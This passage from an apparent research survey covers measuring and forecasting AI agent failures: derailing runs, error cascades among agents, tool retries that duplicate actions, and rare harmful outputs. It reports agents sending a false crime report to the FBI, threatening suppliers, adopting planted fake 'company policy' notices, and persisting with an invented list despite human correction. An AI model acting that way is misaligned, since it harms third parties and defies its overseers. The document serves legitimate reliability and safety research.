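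Resource consistency seems the most likely of the twelve metrics to catch a runaway loop, because it compares what repeated runs cost. Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the costs by their mean, then raise e to the negative of that ratio to get the score. With only five runs, however, the ratio has an upper limit. If four runs cost $1 each, the score is about 0.16 when the fifth costs $50 and about 0.14 when it costs $5,000. They also describe the metric as covering only successful runs, which would exclude most runaway loops.

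### Drift from the usual path

Lee used the mixed results in Toolathlon to find out how failed runs differ from successful ones. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by models in the same family as the one being scored. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with this list, divided by the number of tools that appear in either the run or the list.

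Adherence was 0.06 higher in successful runs than in failed runs of the same model on the same task. The difference is statistically clear but modest, and the successful runs were closer to the list in only about 60% of the pairs. The gap was not clear halfway through a run and became detectable only at the three-quarter mark. Lee concludes that agents drift off the usual path gradually instead of making one fatal mistake.

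The drift reinforces itself to some extent. Normally, about 18% of calls were to tools off the list. After one such call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list too than after a call to a tool on the list.

This is a rare direct measurement of how strongly one unusual step leads to another. If each call depends only on the one before it, 22.7 points corresponds to a loop gain of 0.227, far below the runaway threshold of 1. The effect would shrink to about 5 points on the second call and 1 point on the third, and each off-list call would cause only about 0.3 more in total. The gain was 0.247 in failed runs and 0.207 in successful ones, so even failed runs were well below the threshold on average. But these are averages, and a few runs could have had a much higher gain.

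It is also unclear whether drift causes failure. An agent already in trouble may turn to unusual tools to recover, which would explain why the gap appears so late. Lee treats the comparison as causal, but acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run could affect both its path and its outcome, and proposes an experiment to settle the question.

Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tested this, and it assumes that a restarted run would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do. The estimate also covers only pairs with mixed results, which an operator can't identify in advance. In those pairs, about 49% of all runs succeeded, so some of the benefit might come simply from trying again.

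Adherence scores would not reveal a runaway loop, because an agent that calls one of the usual tools 500 times has still used only usual tools. A single retry is also a weak warning sign, since agents retried the same tool after about 47% of errors in both successful and failed runs.

### Detecting meltdowns

Khanal and colleagues looked directly for runs in which the agent's behavior broke down. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing that would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, attempted each task three times with each of two kinds of agent software. Removing duplicates left 23,392 runs.

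With the simpler software, the mean success rate fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues argue that success declines faster than it would if every step had the same independent chance of failure, so early errors must make later ones more likely. If every step did have the same independent chance of failure, a task with four times as many steps would have a success rate equal to the fourth power of the shorter task's rate. On tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, Qwen3 30B succeeded 22% of the time, below the 33% predicted by this calculation. But eight of the ten models did better than predicted.

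An agent whose errors lead to more errors can succeed more often than one whose errors are independent, but have much worse failures. Suppose an agent averages one error per run, and a single error is enough to fail the run. If the errors are independent, about 37% of runs have none. If the errors come in bursts of 20 but the average stays the same, about 95% of runs have none, and the other 5% have at least 20 each.

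The study also measures the ratio of the variance of results on longer tasks to the variance on shorter ones. The strongest models have the highest ratios, which Khanal and colleagues read as a sign of capability. But the average success rates almost entirely determine the ratio, because the variance of a pass-or-fail result with success rate p is p × (1 − p). Using only the success rates, this formula gives a ratio of 2.4 for MiniMax M2.5, compared with the reported 2.6, and 1.26 for Qwen3 32B, exactly as reported.

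Khanal and colleagues detect what they call a meltdown by computing the entropy of the agent's tool use in each window of five calls. Entropy is −Σ p × log₂ p, where p is each tool's share of the calls. It is zero if the agent uses only one tool and rises as the calls spread over more tools. The detector reports a meltdown when entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier.

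| Five calls | Entropy in bits | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One tool five times | 0 | No |
| Two tools, used three times and twice | 0.97 | No |
| Three tools, none used more than twice | 1.52 | No |
| Four tools, one used twice | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |

The detector fires when an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls and its calls have become more varied. A healthy agent could do that by listing a folder, reading a file, editing it, running a test and looking up an error message. An agent stuck in a tight loop can't trigger the detector, because even if it rotates through three tools, it stays below the four-tool threshold.

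On the longest tasks, the detector reported meltdowns in 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3 and 13% by MiniMax M2.5, two of the three strongest models. The rate was 4% for the third, Kimi K2.5, and zero for the other seven models. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes turn into repeated calls to the same tool with slightly different inputs. But repeated calls to one tool would lower the entropy. A simpler explanation is that strong models use a wider range of tools, and that some of the reported meltdowns are ordinary work. The researchers have not yet compared the detector's reports with human judgements of which runs went wrong, so the 19% shows how often DeepSeek V3's tool use was varied, but not necessarily how often it melted down.

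A separate rule in the study's software stopped any run in which the agent made the same call with the same inputs three times within six steps. This is a sensible way to control costs, and it would catch many of the tight loops that the entropy measure misses. But it also prevented the experiment from showing how long such loops would have lasted.

### Long runs that derail

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) let agents run a simulated vending machine business for much longer. An agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and have a second agent restock the machine. Nine models had five runs each, with up to 2,000 messages per run, and were scored on the agent's final net worth.

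Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest mean, $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who did the task once. But only three of its five runs made a profit. The worst ended at $476 without selling anything. The other unprofitable run must have ended between $476 and $500, so the three profitable runs averaged about $3,375. OpenAI's o3-mini had a much lower mean, $907, but made a profit in four of five runs.

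All nine models had runs that derailed, usually after the same small mistake. On the morning of a delivery date, the agent would assume that the order had already arrived, though the goods might come later that day. The second agent then reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. The agent could have recovered by waiting a few hours, but it often treated the report as a crisis.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed, announced its closure, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of not delivering and threatened legal action every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing out its tool calls as ordinary text, so nothing happened for about 1,300 messages. Agents rarely recovered, although one using Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business dead and,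 more than 800 messages later, resumed selling.

These are clear examples of destabilizing episodes. Everything an agent wrote became part of the text it read at the next step, so an agent with a false belief kept writing text that it could then read as evidence for that belief. Running out of memory does not seem to explain the episodes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued to sell for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and across the models there was almost no relationship between when memory filled up and when sales stopped. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their own history did worse, which is consistent with old mistakes leading to new ones but doesn't prove that they do.

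The score reflected little of this behavior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run lost only $24, and the benchmark deducts nothing for threatening a supplier or sending a false report to the police. A real company might care much more about those messages than about the money.

A successor, Vending-Bench 2, adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the main score is an agent's bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. A model that finishes every run with $10,000 would tie with one that finishes four runs with $12,500 and the fifth with nothing.

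### What three to five runs per task cannot show

Running an agent three to five times on each task can identify tasks on which it is clearly inconsistent, but passing every run is weak evidence that it is reliable. An agent that fails a task a third of the time will pass it three times in a row about 30% of the time. If it fails 1% of the time, five runs will include a failure only about 5% of the time.

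Pooling runs from many tasks helps detect a rare episode if it is equally likely on all of them. If its chance is 1 in 1,000 per run, the 955 basic runs per model in the study by Rabanser and colleagues would have about a 62% chance of including at least one. The chance would be about 90% for the roughly 2,300 runs per model in the study by Khanal and colleagues, and 0.5% for the five runs of Vending-Bench.

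The limits on run length also hide how large an episode could get. Khanal and colleagues limited runs to 70 steps and 120,000 input tokens (pieces of text). Backlund and Petersson's runs were far longer, each taking five to ten hours and about 25 million tokens. At that length, the 300 clean runs needed to show that fewer than 1% of runs derail would take about 7.5 billion tokens per model.

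## Experiments that inject one error and follow its spread

If agents form a false belief on their own in one run in 1,000, a tester needs about 100,000 runs to collect 100 examples. A tester who plants the false belief at a chosen point gets an example in every run, and can then count how many later steps or agents adopt it. Engineers call this fault injection and have long used it on computer networks, for instance by deleting or delaying real traffic. According to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faulty messages between agents, many such faults are too rare or too dependent on timing to wait for, and some would be unsafe to reproduce in a live system.

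Planting the error also shows where a failure began, because the tester can run the same task with and without the error and compare the results. After a natural failure, an investigator has to work back from a wrong answer through many messages, and any of several mistakes might have caused it.

Injecting an error shows how likely it is to spread, but not how often such errors arise naturally. The rate of episodes is the product of the two. Suppose a planted error takes over a group of agents in 90% of runs. The group will fail about nine times in 1,000 runs if such errors arise naturally once in 100 runs, but about nine times in a million if they arise once in 100,000. The fault rates used in the experiments aren't estimates of the natural rate, because testers choose them to produce plenty of data. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*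 (2026) uses rates of up to 50% per tool step. At 50%, a task with ten such steps would avoid all faults about once in 1,000 runs.

### A false notice in a group of agents

*From Spark to Fire* followed one planted error through six popular frameworks for building groups of agents. The error was a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, placed in one agent's standing instructions. An agent counted as having adopted the error if its output repeated the notice or relied on it, but not if it rejected the notice.

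In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end. In the sixth, an average of 89% of agents had. Some groups included an agent to review the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

The arrangement of the agents mainly affected how fast the error spread. In a chain, where each agent hands its work to the next, the error advanced one agent at a time. In a star, where a central agent directs the others, it spread to all the workers once the central agent adopted it. Where all the agents read one shared conversation, it reached every agent within three steps. But the groups had only three or four agents, so these differences amount to a few messages. Where the error started made a larger difference. In the two star-shaped frameworks, an error planted in the central agent reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached an average of only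 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

These rates also depend on how authoritative the notice appears. Developers train language models to follow standing instructions, so the experiment partly measures obedience. When the researchers instead inserted a false claim as a plain message, it almost never reached the final product, except in one framework on maths problems, where it did in 47% of runs. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it reached the final product in 77 to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks.

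### How exposure adds up

*From Spark to Fire* models the spread with a formula for s_i(t), the probability that agent i holds the error in round t:

s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏ (1 − β × s_j(t))]

The first term is the probability that the agent already held the error and keeps it. An agent that holds the error drops it in each round with probability δ, by forgetting or correcting it. The second term covers an agent that did not hold the error, which has probability 1 − s_i(t), and adopts it because at least one neighbour passes it on. A neighbour that holds the error passes it on with probability β, so the chance that neighbour j does not pass it on is 1 − β × s_j(t). The symbol ∏ multiplies these chances over all the neighbours whose output the agent reads, which gives the chance that none of them passes the error on.

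The researchers estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025 for a group in which every agent reads every other. An agent that hears the error from one neighbour therefore has a 37% chance of adopting it in that round. With two neighbours, the chance that neither passes it on is 0.63², or 40%, so the agent has a 60% chance of adopting it. With three, the chance of adopting it is 75%.

The calculation treats the neighbours as independent, which is doubtful. An agent with good grounds for rejecting a claim will probably reject it from all three. But if an agent takes repetition as confirmation, it may be more than 75% likely to accept the claim, even when all three neighbours copied it from the same source.

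The estimates also come from tests with random codewords, which are an easier case than false claims. The researchers planted a codeword in groups of five agents and tracked it for five rounds, with 20 trials per arrangement. A codeword is easy to detect, but agents have no reason to dispute it, so the estimates describe how agents copy text better than how they come to believe a claim. The formula's typical error was 3 to 7 percentage points for codewords and about 17 for real attack messages.

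The researchers derive a test from the formula, by which a small error grows at first only if β × ρ exceeds δ. The value of ρ depends only on which agents read which others. It is 4 when each of five agents reads the other four, and 0 for a one-way chain, so by this test a chain never amplifies an error. Yet in the fitted model, the codeword reaches 92% of the agents in the chain, not far below the 98% in the fully connected group. Each agent in a chain passes an error to at most one other, so the branching ratio can't exceed 1, but an error that agents almost never drop can reach the end of a short chain without multiplying. The researchers call the test a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated prediction.

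### Detecting an error and blocking it

The defence in *From Spark to Fire* intercepts every message between agents, splits it into individual claims and compares each with a record of confirmed claims. It returns contradicted claims to the sender for rewriting. Depending on the setting, it either checks uncertain claims or forwards them with a warning.

In three frameworks, this protection kept the planted error out of the final product in 89% of runs at the fastest setting and 94% at the strictest, compared with 32% when each agent reviewed its own messages before sending them. It used more tokens, about 21,000 per safe and usable result at the fastest setting and 58,000 at the strictest, compared with 13,000 for self-review.

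With blocking switched off, detection barely helped, keeping the error out in 3% of runs, compared with 2% with no defence. Two rival defences kept the error out in 76% and 79% of runs, but often by halting the work, and only 16% and 11% of their runs ended with a product that was both safe and usable. The results may be worse elsewhere, because the attackers did not adapt to the defence and the checks relied partly on a knowledge base that the researchers had built.

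### Predicting the spread from single agents

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how each agent responds to an error and used these measurements to predict the effect on the whole group. They ran the same question with and without a planted error, and a language model scored how much each agent's input and output changed. If each agent's output changes half as much as its input, a chain of three agents passes on an eighth of the original change. Where several paths meet, their contributions add up.

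The researchers tested this on three language models and six arrangements of agents. The predictions ranked the conditions by how strongly the final output responded, with an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A simpler method that ignored the agents in between had a correlation of 0.47. Predictions of the response's size were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. An operator could therefore use the method to find the most exposed arrangement, but not to estimate how much damage an error would do there.

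Yu and colleagues also measured the effect on final answers. A factual error in material that all the agents read lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same kind of error given to only one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points. Without a planted error, the largest model had the highest accuracy in every arrangement, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared material was wrong.

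### Chains in which errors shrink

In *Hallucination Cascade*, errors that arose naturally tended to shrink along the chain of agents. Each agent received a question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The researchers scored each answer for unsupported claims. In 250 chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the last, an amplification factor of 0.64. In 250 chains of two agents, the factor was 0.84. The paper also planned chains of five and seven agents and runs with planted errors, but it reports no results for them.

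Some of this decline probably reflects the choice of models. Each model's average score exactly matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main experiment and that LLaMA-3-70B wrote only third. LLaMA might have scored lower in any position. In a separate test of different orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at about 0.33, below the 0.42 it scored when writing first. Revision therefore does seem to help, but by less than the main result suggests.

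Outcomes for individual claims also varied around the average. From one agent to the next, about 55% of the tracked claims were corrected or weakened, while 7% got worse. Later agents also deleted or wrongly changed some true claims, and factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9% over three agents. A group with an amplification factor below 1 can therefore still have occasional runs in which an error grows.

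All three studies found that an error's effect depends heavily on its route through the group. An error in a central agent or in shared material does far more harm than one in a single worker. However, an error in shared material doesn't really cascade, because every agent receives it directly.

The results conflict on whether agents amplify errors. The planted notice reached every agent in five frameworks, an error at one agent barely changed the final answers in Yu and colleagues' experiments, and unsupported claims became rarer along the revising chains. Much of the conflict may come from what the researchers counted and what they asked the agents to do. Several agents can repeat a false notice without making the final answer wrong. An agent is also more likely to question an answer it was asked to improve than a notice it treats as an instruction.

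Errors that nobody injected can also spread widely. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. A tester who tracked only messages would have missed the file that sustained the error.

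### When a failed call has already worked

Errors can also enter through tools. Suppose an agent calls a program to send a customer a welcome message. The program sends it, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent gets a timeout, treats the message as unsent and tries again, so the customer receives two. A call can also partly succeed, as when an invoice program creates an entry but fails to fill in the amount. An agent that retries may then create a second entry.

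In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) simulated such faults in two office tasks. In the first, an agent had to set up a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. In the second, it had to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the agent had sent the request, and others took effect late, only in part or in conflict with another change. An unprotected agent had the following results.

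| Fault level | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer task: successful runs | 92% | 84% | 64% |
| Customer task: runs with duplicate actions | 20% | 44% | 72% |
| Invoice task: successful runs | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice task: runs with duplicate actions | 32% | 52% | 76% |

On the invoice task, the success rate barely changed while duplicates spread to three-quarters of the runs. Success was measured only by whether the right invoice was there at the end, so anything else the agent had written during the run didn't affect the score.

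A protected version checked whether an action had taken effect before repeating it, and labeled each request so that the receiving program could recognize a repeat. This agent completed the customer task every time, and the share of runs with duplicates fell to 20% on both tasks at the highest fault level. The check can fail when an update appears late, because the agent sees the old state and repeats an action that worked. In a separate comparison on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for one that checked and then retried if necessary, and 58% for one that retried without checking.

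The unprotected agent performed poorly by design, since its instructions told it to retry without checking. Each setting had only 25 runs, so the 64% is compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 80%. The software allowed only one retry per action, so the experiment shows how duplicates begin but not whether they could grow into a runaway loop. If timeouts were independent, they would cause only 0.35 retries per call even without a limit, and the retries would die out. They might not die out on an overloaded service, where retries cause more timeouts, as in the metastable failures described earlier.

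### Faults that agents handle well

Most of the models Rabanser and colleagues tested coped well with failed tools. The type of fault seems to explain much of the difference. In their published procedure, a failed call never takes effect, so repeating it is harmless. The testing software also retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. About a tenth of the faults remain after all three retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a nominal fault rate of 20% leaves the agent with a failure in about 2% of calls.

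Other tests use similarly mild faults. In *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a recoverable fault produces an error message instead of running the tool. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), no fault leaves the environment half-changed, and later calls work normally, so recovery is always possible.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) provides the best evidence that fault type matters, because it tested the same agents on several kinds of fault. Its software records every tool response in a run, then repeats the run with one response altered. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success rate on timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. When a tool returned out-of-date information, that agent succeeded only 30% to 40% of the time, whatever the researchers tried. In most failures, the agent confidently used a wrong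 result, with no crash or error message.

A retry works when the agent knows that a call failed and the call changed nothing. It does not help with a wrong result that looks right, and it does harm when the call has already worked. Tests built mostly from clear, harmless errors will make agents look more robust than they are. But Mansoor and colleagues changed the instructions as well as the faults, so their results can't show how often an agent acting on its own judgement would create duplicates.

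### Agreement among failed recoveries

Testers can also start a run from a point where the agent is already in trouble. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 12 saved states from failed programming tasks and tested whether three versions of GPT-5.6 did best by retrying, verifying the work so far or handing over to another agent. They tried each response eight times from each state with each model, for 864 attempts. They then compared separate batches of attempts to see whether the same response, or the same set of tied responses, performed best in each.

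With one attempt per response in each batch, the batches for the model Luna agreed 85.4% of the time. Despite this apparent stability, the chosen responses succeeded in only 1.4% of fresh attempts. In every case of agreement, all three responses had failed in both batches and tied at zero. The low success rate is partly explained by the model failing to follow the recovery procedure correctly in more than half of the 864 attempts. Sol, the most successful of the three models at 8.3%, had the lowest agreement because occasional successes broke ties.

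Xu and colleagues also prove that a tester can't tell from a record of winners alone whether recovery works. Suppose one response succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%. In each round, the first wins alone with probability 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, the second wins alone with probability 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%, and they tie in the other 74%. If the success rates are instead 20% and 10%, the first wins alone with probability 0.2 × 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.1, so all three percentages are the same. The tester can't distinguish the two cases, however many rounds they run, unless they also record how often the responses succeed.

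Agreement can also fall without a loss of quality. On a set of planning tasks, one model's agreement dropped from 40% to 8% as the number of attempts per response rose from one to four, because more attempts broke more ties. Its success rate stayed at about 76%. Xu and colleagues recommend publishing three figures alongside agreement: the share of comparisons in which everything failed, the chosen response's success on fresh attempts, and the success rate of all responses together. Testers can calculate all three from data they already have.

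## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Few developers have the resources for the millions of clean runs needed to rule out a one-in-a-million failure, and planting errors doesn't show how often they occur naturally. Several research groups have therefore tried to estimate the rates of failures too rare to count. Some extrapolate from inputs that came close to causing a failure, while others make failures artificially common and then adjust the estimated rate to correct for this. Nearly all of this work concerns single replies by language models.

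### Scoring inputs that have not failed

The elicitation probability of an input is the probability that a model responds to it with a specified behaviour. A tester who samples one reply per input sees only whether that reply failed, so two inputs with safe replies look identical even if one would cause a failure once in 50 replies and the other once in a billion.

Many inputs that look safe have a measurable probability of eliciting a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word. When it chose words partly at random and replied to each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

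A tester can estimate an elicitation probability by collecting many replies. If the behaviour is one exact piece of text, the tester can also calculate the probability directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in the text gives the probability of the whole text. This works even when the result is one in a trillion, so a test with no failures can still show which inputs came closest to failure and how quickly risk rises towards the most unusual inputs.

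### Extending a line from the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this information to forecast the riskiest input that a model will meet in use. Their method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, so sorting the inputs by score or by p gives the same order. A probability of one in a million scores −2.63, 1% scores −1.53, and 50% scores 0.37.

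The next step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel. Under a Gumbel distribution, the share of values above ψ is 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = e^(−(ψ − μ)/β), and μ and β set the distribution's position and width. When ψ is high, ε is small and the share is almost exactly ε. The logarithm of ε is a straight line in ψ, so if S is the share of inputs that score above ψ, then for high scores

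log S = a × ψ + b

with a = −1/β and b = μ/β.

To find a and b, the tester takes the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 inputs, the highest score gets a share of 1/1,001, the second 2/1,001 and so on, and ordinary least squares fits a line through the ten points. The riskiest of n inputs should have roughly the score that one input in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives −log n = a × ψ + b, and therefore

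ψ = −(log n + b)/a

(Jones and colleagues print this last formula with a minus sign before b, which contradicts their preceding line.)

Suppose a test of 1,000 inputs gives a = −5 and b = −14.5. For 100,000 inputs in deployment, log n is 11.51, so the forecast score is −(11.51 − 14.5)/(−5), or −0.60. Converting this score with p = exp(−e^(−ψ)) gives an elicitation probability of 16%.

| Score that one input exceeds in | ψ | Elicitation probability |
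|---|---|---|
| 100 (within the test) | −1.98 | 0.07% |
| 1,000 (edge of the test) | −1.52 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.06 | 5.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.60 | 16% |

If all inputs followed this line, a test with one reply to each of 1,000 inputs would show no failures about 94% of the time. In deployment, one reply to each of 100,000 inputs would produce about six failures.

### How accurate the forecasts were

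Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 inputs for each of 19 requests for dangerous information. For four models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these inputs to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their method fits a line to the ten highest test scores. They compared it with a log-normal fit, which in effect fits a bell curve to all the scores.

The line's forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and the log-normal fit's by 2.4, a factor of about 250. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit's in 72%, and a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence.

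Of the forecasts from the line, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders on average. Those misses were mostly on tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. But a developer who relied on a single forecast could not tell whether it was one of the bad ones.

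Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 inputs reduced the line's average error from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, but reduced the log-normal fit's error only from 2.4 to 2.3. In a larger test, the ten highest scores lie further out in the tail, while ordinary inputs still determine the shape of the bell curve.

These results concern the probability of one exact text, which takes little compute to calculate but excludes other wordings of the same answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled replies from one model and counted any that contained a key piece of the answer. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also tested whether a model would choose options such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions, using 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for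 the log-normal fit.

In all of these experiments, the simulated use was at most 1,000 times as large as the test, and both drew their inputs from the same source. Real use can involve billions of inputs, and people change what they ask as they learn what a model can do.

### Three reasons a forecast misses

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically where the errors come from. One source is random variation in which inputs the test contains. The method assumes that one input in 1,001 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores, but by chance the test may contain a one-in-10,000 input, or nothing rarer than one in 300. This noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. With ten points, it raises the forecast on average, which may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

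Curvature can also make the forecast wrong, because the line is accurate only if the tail stays straight far beyond the test. If scores rise faster than the line among unusual inputs, the forecast will be too low, and if they level off, it will be too high.

The remaining part appears when the test lacks a kind of input that occurs in use. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the grids contain many traps. A test of 96 grids will contain none of these about 87% of the time, but 1,920 grids in use will include about three. When the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary grids. Drawing the line differently would not solve this, because scores on ordinary grids may contain no information about how the agent behaves near traps.

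Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real prompts that a public collection of chats had marked as toxic. The score was the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had generated the inputs for each request from a single template, so their test sets probably contained most of the kinds of input that mattered. Real prompts are more varied, and the results suggest that the method is then more likely to underestimate the risk.

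### Training a model to be easier to forecast

To reduce forecasting errors, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small group that represents the test and a large group that represents actual use. They use the small group to forecast the highest scores in the large group, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

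They tested this on the grids and on a game in which users try to make a language model reveal a secret password. On new inputs, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of 14 on the grids and about 60 in the password game, so the errors themselves shrank roughly fourfold and eightfold. Ordinary training for higher reward did just as well on the grids, reducing the squared error by a factor of 15, but training the model directly against leaks in the password game reduced it by a factor of less than six.

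A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one password experiment without safeguards, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of a leak on new inputs rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that works by raising an input's risk score.

The gains were smaller on the real toxic prompts. The first attempts ruined the models' replies, but a gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Both main tests were built so that the original forecast would usually fail, which left plenty of room for improvement.

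### Importance sampling

A tester can also estimate the rate of rare failures without extrapolating, by making them more common in the test and then correcting the estimate for that change. This is called importance sampling, and Uesato and colleagues did it with dangerous starting conditions. Angell and colleagues apply it to a language model's replies. They alter the model so that it gives harmful replies more often, collect replies from the altered version, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered version.

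The estimated failure rate is the average of h × p/q over replies sampled from the altered model, where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, and p and q are the reply's probabilities under the original and altered models. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the altered model once in five. If every harmful reply is 2,000 times more likely under the altered model, each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. About 100 of 500 sampled replies will be harmful. They add up to 0.05 failures, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful reply.

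Angell and colleagues alter the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity, which pushes it towards harmful replies. To keep the altered model similar to the original, they can also mix in the original's choices or switch back to it after the first few words. This let them estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 replies. Across their benchmarks, the method matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

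The lowest estimates are less certain. Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 directly sampled replies per request, enough for a one-in-10,000 failure to appear about once, and left out requests where this sampling found no failures. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, far too low for this check to confirm.

A more general danger is that the altered model might fail in only some of the ways the original does. Suppose half of the original's harmful replies are step-by-step instructions and half are stories that contain the same information. If the altered model often writes the instructions but almost never the stories, most estimates will look stable but be about half the true rate. Very rarely, a story will appear with an enormous weight and make the estimate far too high, which is why the method is still right on average.

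Angell and colleagues also found that small changes to an input can greatly change the risk of a harmful response. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in eight million to 28%. An accurate estimate for one input may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from a nearly identical one. To forecast risk on new inputs, they combine many such estimates with extreme value theory.

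In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) extended importance sampling to much rarer events by retraining the altered model. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in ten million, it used on average over 800 times less computing than direct sampling, even with retraining included. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, it needs no examples of the failure, only a related signal to train on. For instance, a developer worried about an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data could train the altered model to issue delete commands more often. But the tests used small models, with at most about 2.6 billion parameters, and simple events chosen because researchers could verify their probabilities.

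### Models seen only from outside

Importance sampling requires the exact probabilities that a model assigns to its words, and both of these versions also alter the model's internals. Outside testers often see only a model's replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) handles this situation with a method that splits one small probability into several larger ones.

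Suppose one prompt in ten produces a reply of more than 1,000 words, one in ten of those produces more than 2,000, and one in ten of those more than 4,000. The probability of a reply that long is then one in 1,000. At each stage, the tester keeps the prompts that passed the threshold and makes small random changes to them, which produces more prompts that pass, so the tester never has to wait for a one-in-1,000 event.

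Eshra and colleagues measured overlong replies and replies that repeat themselves, so their experiment comes closest of these to studying a runaway loop. They estimated the probability of severe cases from as few as 200 replies. They tested ten models with public weights, and tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for overlong replies.

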